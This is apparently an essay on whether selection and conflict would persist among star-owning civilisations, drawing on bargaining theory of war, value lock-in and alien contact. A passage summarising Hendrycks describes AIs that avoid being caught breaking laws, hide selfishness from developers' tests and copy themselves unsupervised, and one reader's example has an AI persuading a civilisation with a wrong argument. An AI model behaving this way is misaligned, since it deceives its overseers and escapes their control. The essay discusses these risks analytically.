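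Bourrat simulated 5,000 "survivors" that could not reproduce. Each had a fixed chance of surviving each round, chosen at random between 0 and 99 per cent. On these assumptions, about 410 should be left after ten rounds and 18 after a hundred. The average chance of surviving the next round rises from about 50 per cent at the start to 91 per cent after ten rounds and 98 per cent after a hundred. Selection is very effective at first, but it uses up the differences among the survivors, and the population eventually dies out.

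The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard thinks persistence is enough for evolution by natural selection. His main example is the quaking aspen, a tree that sends up new trunks from a shared root system. One aspen can cover more than 100 acres and live for thousands of years, and it succeeds by growing and lasting, without producing separate offspring. Papale (2021) replies in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction* that this growth is still reproduction at a smaller scale, because trunks produce trunks. If nothing in the tree produced anything new, it would die before it could accumulate useful changes.

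The biologist W. Ford Doolittle focuses on the processes organisms carry out rather than on the organisms themselves, an idea he and his colleagues call "It's the song not the singer". A chemical cycle in the soil can last as long as some microbes perform each step, even if one species replaces another. An institution could likewise outlast the people who work for it, and institutions better at replacing them would tend to last longer.

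Papale tries to separate what all these cases share from what produces complex adaptations such as eyes. The mix can change if individuals differ in ways that affect their success and the population has "memory", meaning the effects of selection aren't lost. Complex adaptations also need "regeneration", meaning something keeps replacing the individuals that disappear. Mathieu Charbonneau had argued in *Populations without Reproduction* that neither memory nor regeneration requires lines of parents and offspring.

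One of Papale's examples is the biologist Joan Roughgarden's model of animals and the microbes that live in them. Each new animal draws its microbes at random from a common pool. Successful animals contribute more microbes to the pool, so helpful microbes spread even though no animal gets its whole set from one parent.

Yamakawa's digital society would work similarly. Its agents have no parents, but its library of designs provides memory, and building new agents provides regeneration. If the society kept using the designs that worked best, selection could continue among the designs even if no agent ever copied itself.

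Zhang and Li (2025), in *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection*, doubt that regeneration without lines of descent can build complex adaptations, and argue that none of the biological examples so far shows this. They leave open whether culture is different. They do agree, as do most defenders of the traditional view, that survival alone can change the makeup of a population.

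Unlike a grain of quartz, which gains nothing when its neighbour turns to clay, an owner of stars might take over a dead neighbour's stars. Suppose that half of a thousand owners face a one-in-a-billion risk of destruction each year and the other half face twice that. After a billion years, about 184 of the safer owners and 68 of the others remain. After five billion, only three or four owners are left, almost certainly all of the safer kind. If survivors take over vacant stars, these few own every star, but selection has no variety left to act on unless they divide or create successors.

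### The traits that would still win

Locust values are a handicap when owners can't rob each other. A locust that wants to burn as much as possible now would sell its later output for fuel, or empty its stores, and soon have little left. At the frontier it could use that fuel to claim more stars, but in a mature steady state there are none to claim. A miser that saved everything would do much better than a locust. Its wealth would grow by about 1 per cent per period relative to that of an owner that saved 99 per cent, so Carlsmith's worry about agents that value resources for their own sake still applies if they are content to hoard them.

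Steadiness would matter nearly as much as patience. An owner that saves 99 per cent of its wealth in nine periods out of ten but only 90 per cent in the tenth does about as well as one that always saves 98 per cent. Over millions of periods, even rare lapses would be ruinous, so owners that could bind their successors would have an advantage over those that trusted each generation to be sensible. Caution about accidents would help for the same reason. Good forecasting would also help while there were still uncertain outcomes to bet on.

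An owner can be patient about using its resources whatever it wants to use them for. Someone who wants as much happiness as possible and someone who wants as many paper clips as possible can be equally patient if neither cares when the happiness or the paper clips come into being. In that case, neither would outgrow the other by saving.

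## Do fixed resources make conflict pay?

Saving makes an owner rich only if nobody takes what it has saved. An ambitious owner can expand without touching its neighbours while unclaimed stars remain, but after that it can gain a star only if someone else gives one up. Every owner then has some reason to fear the others and to arm. Its neighbours arm in response, and energy that could have supported more people or an orchestra goes into weapons. If the best-armed owner can take everything from the rest, no owner can safely put less energy into weapons than its rivals do, and the amount used for weapons may rise until little is left for anything else.

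### War without a government

In a 2018 article for Nautilus, the philosopher Émile P. Torres argued that settling space could make human extinction more likely. Torres was inspired by the political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose book *Dark Skies* warns that many technologies for expanding into space are also weapons. For example, a civilisation that can steer an asteroid away from a planet can also steer one towards it.

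Torres expects settlers on different worlds to diverge, through natural selection and deliberate changes to their bodies and minds, until their descendants can barely understand one another. They would have little basis for trust. Each would build defences in case of attack, which the others might take for preparations to attack. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even if everyone wants peace.

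The philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that people escape such fears by setting up a government with a monopoly on force. Torres thinks distance rules this out. If a colony at Gliese 581 d, about 20 light years away, called for help, the message would take 20 years to reach Earth, and a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take another 80 to get there. Deterrence might also fail because, with billions of civilisations, the victim of an attack might not know whom to retaliate against. An owner might then strike first merely because a neighbour could become dangerous later.

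The legal philosopher John Danaher examines the argument in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018). He reports that Torres also considered whether democracy or trade could keep the peace without a government, since democracies tend not to fight each other and countries that trade tend not to either. Torres replied that nothing guarantees that colonies will be democratic or will trade. The worry about trade is more serious in a mature steady state, because some owners may have nothing to gain from it.

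Danaher's own objection is that people fall into Hobbes's trap when they compete for the same scarce things. Colonies that share no resources and rarely communicate have less reason to fight, and he asks why anyone should care what neighbours 200 light years away are doing. This is convincing for owners who are content with what they have, but an owner that wants as many stars as possible would care a great deal.

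In a longer reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astrobiologist Milan Ćirković argues that natural selection produced aggression and territoriality, and that minds that design their own successors would leave these traits behind. He also thinks some of the weapons Torres imagines are impossible. Freeing all the Milky Way's stars from its gravity, for instance, would require more energy than converting the entire mass of 3,000 Suns would release, and the destruction would take tens of millions of years.

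Ćirković mainly argues that interstellar conquest would be unprofitable. Defenders of a planetary system would have better information, shorter supply lines and more concentrated forces than invaders who had crossed interstellar space. Defenders who were losing could destroy much of what the invaders had come for. Raiders would also have no need to attack anyone, because billions of undefended stars would remain even if settlers had claimed 99 per cent of the galaxy.

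The argument about undefended stars no longer applies once every star has an owner, but the argument about the defenders' advantages still does. Future minds might still fight even if they lacked an instinct for aggression, since political scientists have found reasons to fight that don't depend on one.

### Why a fixed total is not enough

War destroys things that both sides want. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why two states that can foresee this don't agree on a settlement instead of fighting.

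Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A has a 0.6 probability of winning all of it, and the war costs each side 10. A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. B should therefore accept any split that leaves it more than 30, which means A gets less than 70. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than war.

If p is A's chance of winning a war against B, and c_A and c_B are the two sides' costs of fighting as fractions of the prize, both sides prefer to war any split that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B. The width of this range equals the total cost of the war.

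The prize in the example cannot grow, so whatever A gains in bargaining, B loses. Both still benefit from avoiding war, because they can divide 100 if they agree but only 80 if they fight. A fixed total therefore does not make war rational. This result assumes that both sides know the odds, that neither prefers a gamble to a guaranteed share worth the same on average, and that they can divide the prize.

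However, peace does not protect existing holdings. If A starts with only 40, it can credibly threaten war, and B would rather give up 10 than fight. Owners that are good at war could gain stars this way, so selection might favour military strength even if nobody fought.

### When power shifts

Now suppose the same prize is available in every period, and the winner of a single war keeps it in all later periods. A's chance of winning is 0.6 today but will be 0.9 from the next period on. Let n be the number of later periods.

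If B fights now, it can expect 40 in each of the n + 1 periods, minus 10 for the war, or 30 + 40n in total. To keep the peace, A can offer B at most the whole of this period's prize, 100. From the next period on, A will be strong enough to leave B only what B could get by fighting then, which is 10 in each of the n remaining periods, minus 10 for the war. Peace is therefore worth at most 100 + 10n − 10 = 90 + 10n to B.

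| Later periods at stake | B's gain from war now | Most that B can get from peace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 110 |
| 3 | 150 | 120 |
| 10 | 430 | 190 |

B prefers war once three or more later periods are at stake. With three, the four periods are worth 400 in total, and war would give B 150 and A 230. Both would do better under an agreement that gave B 160 and A 240, but A would have an incentive to break it once it was stronger, and nobody could stop it. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. He stresses that the declining side fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, and that it need not expect an attack.

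Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. German leaders were willing to risk war in 1914 partly because Russia was becoming stronger, although Fearon doubts that this alone caused the war.

How large the shift must be depends on what war destroys. In the example, the loss from war occurs only once, so very patient owners might fight over a tiny change. If A's chance rose only from 0.6 to 0.61, B would still prefer war if more than 60 later periods were at stake. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) instead assumes that war permanently destroys a share d of the prize. Very patient owners are then sure to fight if Δ(1 − d) is greater than d, where Δ is the rise in A's chance of winning. If war permanently destroys a fifth of the prize, they are sure to fight when A's chance rises by more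 than 25 percentage points.

Powell's version seems closer to the position of owners who live on stored energy, because they could rebuild factories after a war but could not replace the fuel burned in it.

The speed of a change also matters, because the two sides can renegotiate during a gradual one. But exchanging offers takes years between neighbouring stars and millions of years between neighbouring groups of galaxies, so a change that would seem slow on Earth might be too fast for renegotiation to keep up.

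### What technological maturity would remove

At technological maturity, nobody can gain an advantage by inventing a new weapon, which removes one of the main sources of large, sudden shifts in power. Power could still shift if owners formed alliances, lost forces in accidents or used up their fuel. Patient owners would grow richer than impatient ones, but their advantage in the earlier examples was only about 1 per cent per period, far too small to cause a war under Powell's condition.

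Some territory is a source of military power, so giving it up makes the next demand harder to refuse. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which one side makes repeated demands and each concession improves its odds of winning a war. As long as the odds change gradually, the other side keeps conceding and never fights. War can break out if a single concession, such as a mountain pass, shifts the odds sharply.

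If few places in space have that kind of importance, a weak owner may be more likely to give up its holdings through a long series of concessions than to be conquered in a war. An owner that has grown stronger could reassure a neighbour by handing over some of what made it stronger. Fearon notes that European powers sometimes did something similar when one of them gained territory.

War can also start without a shift in power. Suppose two owners each have an income of 50 per period and must spend 15 of it on arms to deter the other, which leaves each with 35. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of their combined income, and the winner would keep the remaining 80 and no longer need arms. If each has an even chance of winning, each can expect an average of 40 per period from war, compared with 35 from armed peace. Each would have the full 50 if both disarmed, but neither could trust the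 other to stay disarmed.

Powell finds this reasoning in a 1953 letter by President Eisenhower, who worried that deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might cost so much that the United States would have to consider starting a war. Reaching technological maturity would not remove the problem and might worsen it, because owners would have to spend resources on deterrence for billions of years. The problem would be less serious with many owners, because an owner that eliminated one neighbour would still have to arm against all the others and so would save much less.

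All of this assumes that owners know when invention has ended. Carlsmith questions whether a civilisation ever acquires all possible technology. Even if one does, its neighbours may not be able to tell, and they would have to allow for a secret weapon.

### Secrets, indivisible prizes and a taste for war

Two sides that disagree about the odds may find no acceptable split. If A thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning and B thinks it has a 70 per cent chance, A wants at least 50 and B at least 60, which together exceed the whole. Comparing evidence may not help, because each side has an incentive to exaggerate its strength, and revealing a battle plan can ruin it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the chances were even. Japan had better intelligence but could not share it without weakening its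 attack.

Technological maturity would only partly help with this. Everyone might understand the same weapons, but an owner could still hide how many it had, and news from a distant star would be years out of date. Powell points out that private information is a poor explanation for long wars, because each side usually learns how strong the other is within a few years of fighting. Secrets therefore seem more likely to start wars in a mature steady state than to prolong them.

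Some prizes are hard to divide. Two princes cannot both sit on one throne, and many believers will not share a holy place. But Powell shows that a lottery would still be better than a war. In the first example, a draw that gave A a 60 per cent chance of the whole prize would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, compared with 50 and 30 from fighting. The loser might not accept the result, however, which is another commitment problem. Energy is also unusually easy to divide, though Earth might not be if many owners' descendants regarded it as sacred.

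An owner that enjoys fighting may demand more than the other side will accept. If A values the fight itself at 5 more than it costs, A will demand at least 65, and B can still agree. If A values it at 35 more than it costs, A will demand at least 95, and B would rather fight than accept 5. So enjoying war rules out a deal only when one side's net gain from the fight itself exceeds the other side's cost. Owners with locust values might enjoy war that much. Carlsmith adds that an arms race with them would be hard to end by agreement, because they would like building weapons.

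Torres also imagines a suicidal cult that uses a particle accelerator to destroy the universe. This would be possible only if empty space is unstable, which Ćirković calls pure speculation. He thinks movements eager to spread their beliefs would usually send messages rather than warships, which take far more energy.

### What lost growth does to people

Bargaining theory mostly assumes that both sides calculate correctly, but real people might stop looking for shared gains if they had never seen an economy grow.

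Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 20,400 US residents for *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*. They asked whether one group's gains tend to come at another's expense, with questions about countries that trade, citizens and non-citizens, ethnic groups, and income classes. They combined the answers into a score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means more zero-sum thinking. People whose families had risen in the income ranking over the generations tended to score lower. People with higher scores tended to favour more redistribution and tighter limits on immigration.

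The finding about families concerns their rank. With or without growth, one family can move up only if another moves down, so a mature steady state could have as much upward mobility as the United States has today.

To study growth directly, the researchers used a single World Values Survey question asked in 72 countries. After allowing for year and country of birth, they found that people who had experienced faster economic growth in their first 20 years thought in less zero-sum terms. The American Economic Association's *How a win–lose mindset affects political and policy preferences* (2026) adds that younger Americans are more zero-sum than older ones, which the researchers attribute to differences in growth during childhood.

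These are correlations, and they concern beliefs rather than violence. Someone who thinks the rich gain at the expense of the poor may want higher taxes without wanting war. Chinoy and colleagues also cite evidence closer to conflict, from South Asian cities where Hindu and Muslim merchants once had to cooperate in long-distance trade. Those cities tend to have more trust and less religious conflict today. Such trade depends on mutual gain, which doesn't require the whole economy to grow.

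In 2004 Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti studied whether slower economic growth led to civil conflict in 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999. They used variation in rainfall to identify changes in growth that conflict could not have caused. They found that a fall of five percentage points in growth raised the chance of civil conflict the following year by about half. Antonio Ciccone later argued that this result depended on how they had measured rainfall, and he found no link between rainfall and conflict in newer data.

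A study of Colombia by Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas suggests why the pattern might vary. Violence rose more in coffee-growing areas when the world price of coffee fell, and more in oil-producing areas when the price of oil rose. Growing coffee takes many workers, so a lower price cuts wages and makes joining an armed group more attractive. Oil production needs few workers, so a higher price mainly increases what armed groups can seize.

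None of this research was done in a world without growth. A sudden loss of income is different from an income that has been steady for a million years, and a rebel in a weak state has little in common with the owner of a galaxy. The Colombian explanation applies best here because it depends only on what people can earn in peace and what they can take by force, and in that respect a store of energy is more like oil than coffee.

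### Can defenders hold a star?

Whether conflict is worthwhile depends most on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Fearon's theory shows how much this matters. In each row of the table, the prize is worth 100 and war causes each side losses worth 10.

| Advantage | A's chance if A attacks | A's chance if B attacks | Shares for A that neither side would fight to change |
|---|---|---|---|
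| Neither | 60% | 60% | 50 to 70 |
| Defender | 45% | 75% | 35 to 85 |
| Attacker | 80% | 40% | None |

A defensive advantage makes a much wider range of existing holdings secure, so a strong neighbour has fewer chances to extract concessions. When attacking first raises one side's chance of winning by more than the combined costs of war, no division is safe, because neither side can trust the other not to strike first, even though a peaceful split would suit both better. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages have rarely been that large and mostly make other causes of war more dangerous.

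Opinions differ widely on whether defenders would have the advantage in space. Ćirković thinks they would, by orders of magnitude, at least between civilisations with similar technology, though he says nobody has made a serious strategic study of the question. Hanson's model of colonisation assumes something similar, and Shulman has said he doesn't know. Torres points out that defences have often lagged behind new weapons, and that a powerful enough weapon could destroy a civilisation during even a brief period of weakness. That danger should shrink once nobody is inventing new weapons, unless the last ones invented favour the attacker.

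Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident that war in space favours the defender, and their certainty surprises him. One reader of his talk put the chance at perhaps 80 per cent, and so estimated that allowing unrestrained competition with locusts would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value on average. That estimate is a personal judgement, but it shows how much depends on whether defenders have the advantage.

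Some of the disagreement may come from treating destruction and conquest as the same thing. A missile launched from 10 light years away at 99 per cent of the speed of light would arrive about 37 days after the light from its launch. Each kilogram would strike with the energy of roughly 130 million tonnes of TNT. A planet might be very hard to protect against that. But an attacker who wanted to own the star would have to send something that could slow down, fight and build, while the defenders used the star's energy against it. It could therefore be easy to kill a star's owners but hard to take the star from them, in which case others would have little reason to attack for resources, though they might still attack out of fear.

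Rich owners with few people might also worry about crowded neighbours. In a discussion on Overcoming Bias, one reader was sure that rich planets could repel attacks by poor ones. Hanson was more cautious, suggesting that among early farmers, the mix of people and equipment that produced most in peacetime may have been quite different from the best mix for defence. He thinks the two are closer today because equipment is so useful in war. If that remains true, it supports Wei Dai's argument that owners would weaken themselves by letting their populations grow too large.

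Defence is hardest for an owner that saves for the long term. An owner that followed the aestivation hypothesis, and kept most of its energy until the universe was colder, would have to guard its store for more than a trillion years. If it used a billionth of the remaining energy on defence each year, half the store would be gone in about 700 million years. To have half left after a trillion years, it would have to use less than one part in a trillion each year. So little defence would deter attackers only if holding the store took vastly less energy than seizing it.

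## Could new variants or outsiders restart competition?

An owner that can repel every attack may still lose its stars to something new. Its successors might want different things, a more competitive type might appear among its neighbours, or a civilisation that evolved elsewhere might arrive. The case for lasting stability mainly covers changes from within.

### How values might stop changing

In his Forethought essay, MacAskill compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably at first but always settles. He thinks values have kept changing partly because rulers die, cannot choose what the next generation will want, and cannot build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes after their deaths. Minds that run on computers could escape all these limits. They would not age, and they could design successors with whatever preferences they liked. They could also edit themselves.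 A religious believer, for example, might make his faith immune to any evidence, and would then have no wish to undo the change.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), software with abilities as broad as a person's, would make it possible to build institutions that pursue the same aims for millions or even trillions of years. Such an institution could store entire minds and consult them about new situations. If its working AI systems drifted as they learned, it could reload an original to check them. If it kept copies in many places, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate effort could destroy them all. They claim that this is feasible but don't predict that anyone will do it.

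Their main example is a single dominant institution, but they think several independent powers could also be stable if each stabilised itself and defence had a strong advantage over attack. Values might even stabilise without much effort if invention had ended, nobody died, anyone could easily give AI systems any goal, and those systems were equally good at gaining power whatever their goals. The last condition is close to Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, so the doubts about that assumption apply here too.

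MacAskill adds that power secured for a short time can become permanent. A government might make itself safe for 10 years, use them to make itself safe for the next 20, then for 40, and so on. Thirty-seven such periods would total more than a trillion years. If the government had a 1 per cent chance of failing in each period, it would have about a 69 per cent chance of lasting that long. But the risk per year would have to halve with each period, which would become very hard to sustain.

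### Majority votes among copies

In reply to a reader, one of the essay's three authors estimated how much redundancy is needed to preserve a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) for a billion years. The estimate starts from a failure rate for ordinary computer memory of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day. At that rate, a single bit has a 0.4 per cent chance of going a billion years without flipping.

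The remedy is to store several copies of each bit and reset them all to the majority value once a day. The majority value is wrong only if at least two of three copies, or three of five, flip on the same day. If p is the daily chance that one copy flips, the results are roughly as follows.

| Copies of each bit | Daily chance that the wrong value wins | Expected errors in a petabyte after a billion years |
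|---|---|---|
| 1 | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4 quadrillion (half of all bits) |
| 3 | 3p² = 6.8 × 10⁻²² | 2 million |
| 5 | 10p³ = 3.4 × 10⁻³² | 0.0001 |

Accidents could also destroy a whole storage site. If each of five sites has a 0.1 per cent chance of losing its data on any day, and the others replace the data within a day, the chance of losing everything in a billion years is about 0.04 per cent. With five copies at each site, this takes 25 copies. Seven copies at each of seven sites, or 49 in all, would be enough for a trillion years, so keeping the data a thousand times as long takes only about twice the storage.

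The calculation assumes that somebody keeps replacing worn-out hardware and that failures are independent, but a flaw in the vote-counting program could corrupt every copy at once.

Another reader asked whether using 24/25 of a civilisation's storage for spare copies would make it less competitive. The reply was that it would if every bit needed such protection, but not if only a few crucial files did, such as the minds of the main decision-makers. Random errors may also weaken a civilisation, much as cancer weakens a body, so even a civilisation that did not care about preserving its values would have reason to correct them. This seems right, so selection need not work against accurate copying.

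### What exact copying cannot prevent

Hanson doubts that immortality leads to stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change. Software can also last forever, but in practice it "consistently rots". Immortality doesn't prevent competition either. Until recently, biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete.

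The comparison with software is weaker in a mature steady state. An old program usually stops working because the machines and programs around it have changed, not because its own bits have. Those surroundings would change less often once invention had ended.

However, an owner that keeps learning might still change its values. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that people seem to store their values in many habits and intuitions, and that new experiences might shift the values of an artificial mind that worked the same way. Error correction can preserve the state of such a mind on a given day, but it cannot stop a million years of further experience from changing the mind.

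A civilisation might also stop serving its values without noticing. One reader of *AGI and Lock-in* imagined a civilisation devoted to creating pleasure, in which an AI claims to have found a way to get twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument for the new design is convincing but wrong, and the civilisation ends up using its resources to make something other than pleasure. A reply on the paper's behalf said that a very cautious civilisation could restrict most AI systems to narrow jobs and forbid anything resembling philosophy, though this seemed a bad idea. The reader objected that new technology often raises philosophical questions. A ban would cause fewer practical problems in a mature steady state, where there would be no new technology.

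Even very rare changes add up across a large population. If each of a trillion owners had a one-in-a-billion chance of changing its values in any million years, about a thousand would change every million years. Most of the new types would soon disappear, because in the standard model of population genetics a single new variant with a small relative advantage s has only about a 2s chance of escaping chance extinction while it is rare. If all thousand had an advantage of 1 per cent, about 20 per million years would establish themselves. If the advantage were one in a billion, one would do so about every 500 billion years. Accurate copying therefore protects well against new types with tiny advantages, but much less well against types with large ones.

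It also doesn't remove the differences that existed at the start, so selection could still act on them. MacAskill summarized his essay in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, and a reader asked whether several immortal institutions with conflicting values would still face natural selection. The reader also expected some of these institutions to want to create beings unlike themselves. MacAskill's best answer is defensive advantage, since institutions that cannot conquer each other could all survive.

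Hanson distinguishes values fixed by an immortal power from values fixed by competition. In the second case, values would be stable because competition had ended, and they would be the winners' values, which need not resemble those of most of the first settlers. Hanson also guesses that values would converge much faster if central organisations regulated competition, so he sees MacAskill's hope of governing the process as a danger in itself.

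### The price of faithful successors

Carlsmith noted that an agent that doesn't mind if its successors have different values needn't use resources to control them. Suppose strict and lax owners each start with half the stars. A strict owner loses 1 per cent of its holdings in each generation because it uses them to check its successors. A lax owner loses nothing, but in each generation 3 per cent of its successors turn out to want something new, and they are equally lax with their own successors. After 100 generations, the lax owners' successors hold 73 per cent of the stars and the strict owners' successors 27 per cent. But only 3.5 per cent of the stars still serve the lax owners' original values, while 27 per cent still serve the strict owners'.

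The lax owners probably have the greatest advantage where there are unclaimed resources or untried ideas, because a hasty new design might gain a lot there. In a mature steady state, an owner could keep using designs it had tested for millions of years. Checking would then take fewer resources, though even a very small amount could matter if successors kept replacing one another for long enough.

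### Selection among designed minds

Hendrycks argues that natural selection will shape AI systems even though people design them. Different users will want different systems, and developers will base new systems on old ones and copy whatever succeeds. One company might tell its AI never to break the law, while another only tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options, so it will generally do better, and other companies will feel pressure to imitate it. Many AI generations could pass in minutes, so selection could act quickly.

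Hendrycks argues that competition limits developers' freedom to breed AIs for good behaviour in the way people have bred animals. If developers select whichever AI keeps them in business, their choice is a form of natural selection. They may also find it hard to detect selfishness in an AI that understands how they are testing it.

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's conditions also cover deliberate breeding, but the claim that selection favours selfishness is about blind selection, which nobody directs. Breeders have made many kinds of dog gentle by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from reproducing. They have also bred fighting dogs, so the outcome depends on what the breeders want.

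Competition between companies need not favour dangerous products. Aviation became safer in a competitive market because passengers cared about safety, regulators enforced standards, and airlines that had accidents could lose customers and lawsuits. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate because it has many uses and engineers understand it less well than they understand aircraft.

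Boudry and Friederich also think selection will lose importance as intelligence grows. People already control the reproduction of livestock and increasingly redesign their own institutions. More intelligent beings could plan their own development and would have little reason to leave it to chance. But they agree with Hendrycks that selection could make AIs selfish and dangerous if the AIs "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for resources over many generations.

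Foresight would work well within one owner's territory, since the owner could decide which minds to run and refuse to copy greedy ones. But no one would have that control over the owners themselves. If cautious owners kept losing stars to reckless ones, reckless owners would become more common, however carefully the cautious ones chose their successors. Owners that foresaw this might agree to prevent it, or they might make themselves reckless first, in which case foresight would only bring the result sooner.

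Hendrycks says that anyone who considers natural selection negligible must argue that adaptation will be slow, that there will be few different agents, and that they will not compete much. Those claims are hard to defend for today's AI companies. Secure ownership could make competition weak and adaptation slow in a mature steady state, but it would not reduce the number of different agents.

### Slow selection in a very long future

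If every holding changes hands once a year and one type of owner has a relative advantage of one in a billion, the 9.2/s formula implies that this type would take about 9 billion years to grow from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent. The smallest stars burn for much longer than that, trillions of years. The table gives the smallest advantage sufficient for such a takeover within each of three periods: an expansion lasting 3 billion years, the 150 billion years or so before neighbouring groups of galaxies lose contact, and 10 trillion years of starlight within one group.

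| Time available | Holdings change hands every year | Every million years | Every billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion years | 1 part in 330 million | 0.3% | More than 2,000% |
| 150 billion years | 1 part in 16 billion | 1 part in 16,000 | 6% |
| 10 trillion years | 1 part in 1.1 trillion | 1 part in 1.1 million | 0.09% |

Shulman's argument about the frontier works because the race ends before a tiny handicap can add up. But if his Eudaimonians had a handicap of one part in a trillion in holding on to their stars, and every star changed hands once a year, their share of the owners would fall from 99 per cent to 1 per cent in about 9 trillion years.

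Luck can outweigh such small advantages in a small population. Among a thousand owners, an advantage much smaller than one in a thousand makes little difference to who wins. If each owner's successor were a copy of a randomly chosen member of the previous generation, chance alone would leave every holding with the descendants of one founder after about 2,000 generations. With a trillion owners, this would take about 2 trillion generations, so a slight advantage has more opportunity to matter in a large population.

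The advantage must also keep favouring the same type. Suppose one type has an average advantage of one in a billion, but changing conditions help or hurt it by about 1 per cent at random each year. The random changes would outweigh the average advantage for about 100 trillion years. One type might still take over, but luck would probably decide which. In a mature steady state, nobody would be inventing anything, so there might be fewer disturbances and small advantages could accumulate more easily.

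All of these figures assume that generations replace one another. An owner that holds the same star for 10 trillion years does not go through 10 trillion generations. If the minds living around the star change every year but its owner stays the same, selection might transform the inhabitants without changing who owns which stars.

### Civilisations from elsewhere

Owners can agree to keep one another's successors under control, but the agreement would not bind a civilisation they have never met. Finnveden and colleagues make an exception for aliens in their case for a dominant institution, because aliens might already be more powerful when the two sides meet. Hanson argues that even a power that ruled Earth's civilisation for a very long time would have to compete with "grabby" aliens in roughly a billion years, which is soon by cosmic standards.

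Hanson and three co-authors developed the idea in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). Grabby aliens are "loud", meaning that they expand and would be easy to notice if they were at all common. The paper tries to explain why people seem to have appeared early. The universe is about 14 billion years old, but some stars will shine for trillions of years, which would seem to give life far more opportunities later. Aliens who filled the universe early would explain our early appearance, because a species like ours could arise only before they arrived.

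The model has three parameters, including how fast the aliens expand and how often they appear. The authors think they can estimate each to within a factor of about four, which still leaves the date of contact quite uncertain. The argument depends on life being possible around small, long-lived stars. If it is not, humans may not be early, and there is less need for aliens to explain when we appeared.

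Nobody has seen an alien civilisation expanding across the sky, which limits how common such visible civilisations can be. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that machines might instead spread quietly, without harvesting energy on the scale of a galaxy. If so, an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence that nobody is on the way. MacAskill estimates a roughly 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe if all life on Earth died out. So contact is a serious possibility, but a mature steady state might also last without it.

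If Hanson is right about when we would meet aliens, contact would come while we were still expanding. A civilisation spreading at nearly the speed of light for a billion years would have settled only about 0.02 per cent of the volume that light leaving today could ever reach. The aliens would then end the frontier race early by claiming the space beyond the settled region. They would also have been through a frontier race of their own, which might have selected for very different traits.

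Suppose aliens met a civilisation whose owners had relaxed and no longer armed or competed. If both sides had reached technological maturity, the aliens would not have better weapons, though they might have more of them ready. A civilisation that had stopped inventing before reaching maturity could be hopelessly behind. But relaxed owners might also have larger reserves, because they had not wasted energy fighting each other.

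How much warning they got would matter too. Ignoring the expansion of space, light from an alien frontier a billion light years away would arrive about 10 million years before ships travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light. If the ships travelled at half the speed of light, the warning would be a billion years. Either would probably be enough for owners who had kept their technical knowledge and could agree on what to do, but quiet aliens might give no such warning.

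If defenders have a strong advantage, the relaxed owners could keep their stars and lose only the territory they had not yet claimed. Otherwise, they would have to arm, and the most warlike among them might gain influence over the rest. Even without a war, owners might copy a more productive way of life from the aliens, sell stars to them or adopt their values. A design that no owner would have produced by mistake could spread in these ways.

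If dark energy stays constant, each group of galaxies will eventually lose contact with the rest, which limits how many outsiders a civilisation can meet. If it fades instead, light from ever more distant civilisations could keep arriving, and a society that had been stable for a trillion years could still meet a new competitor.
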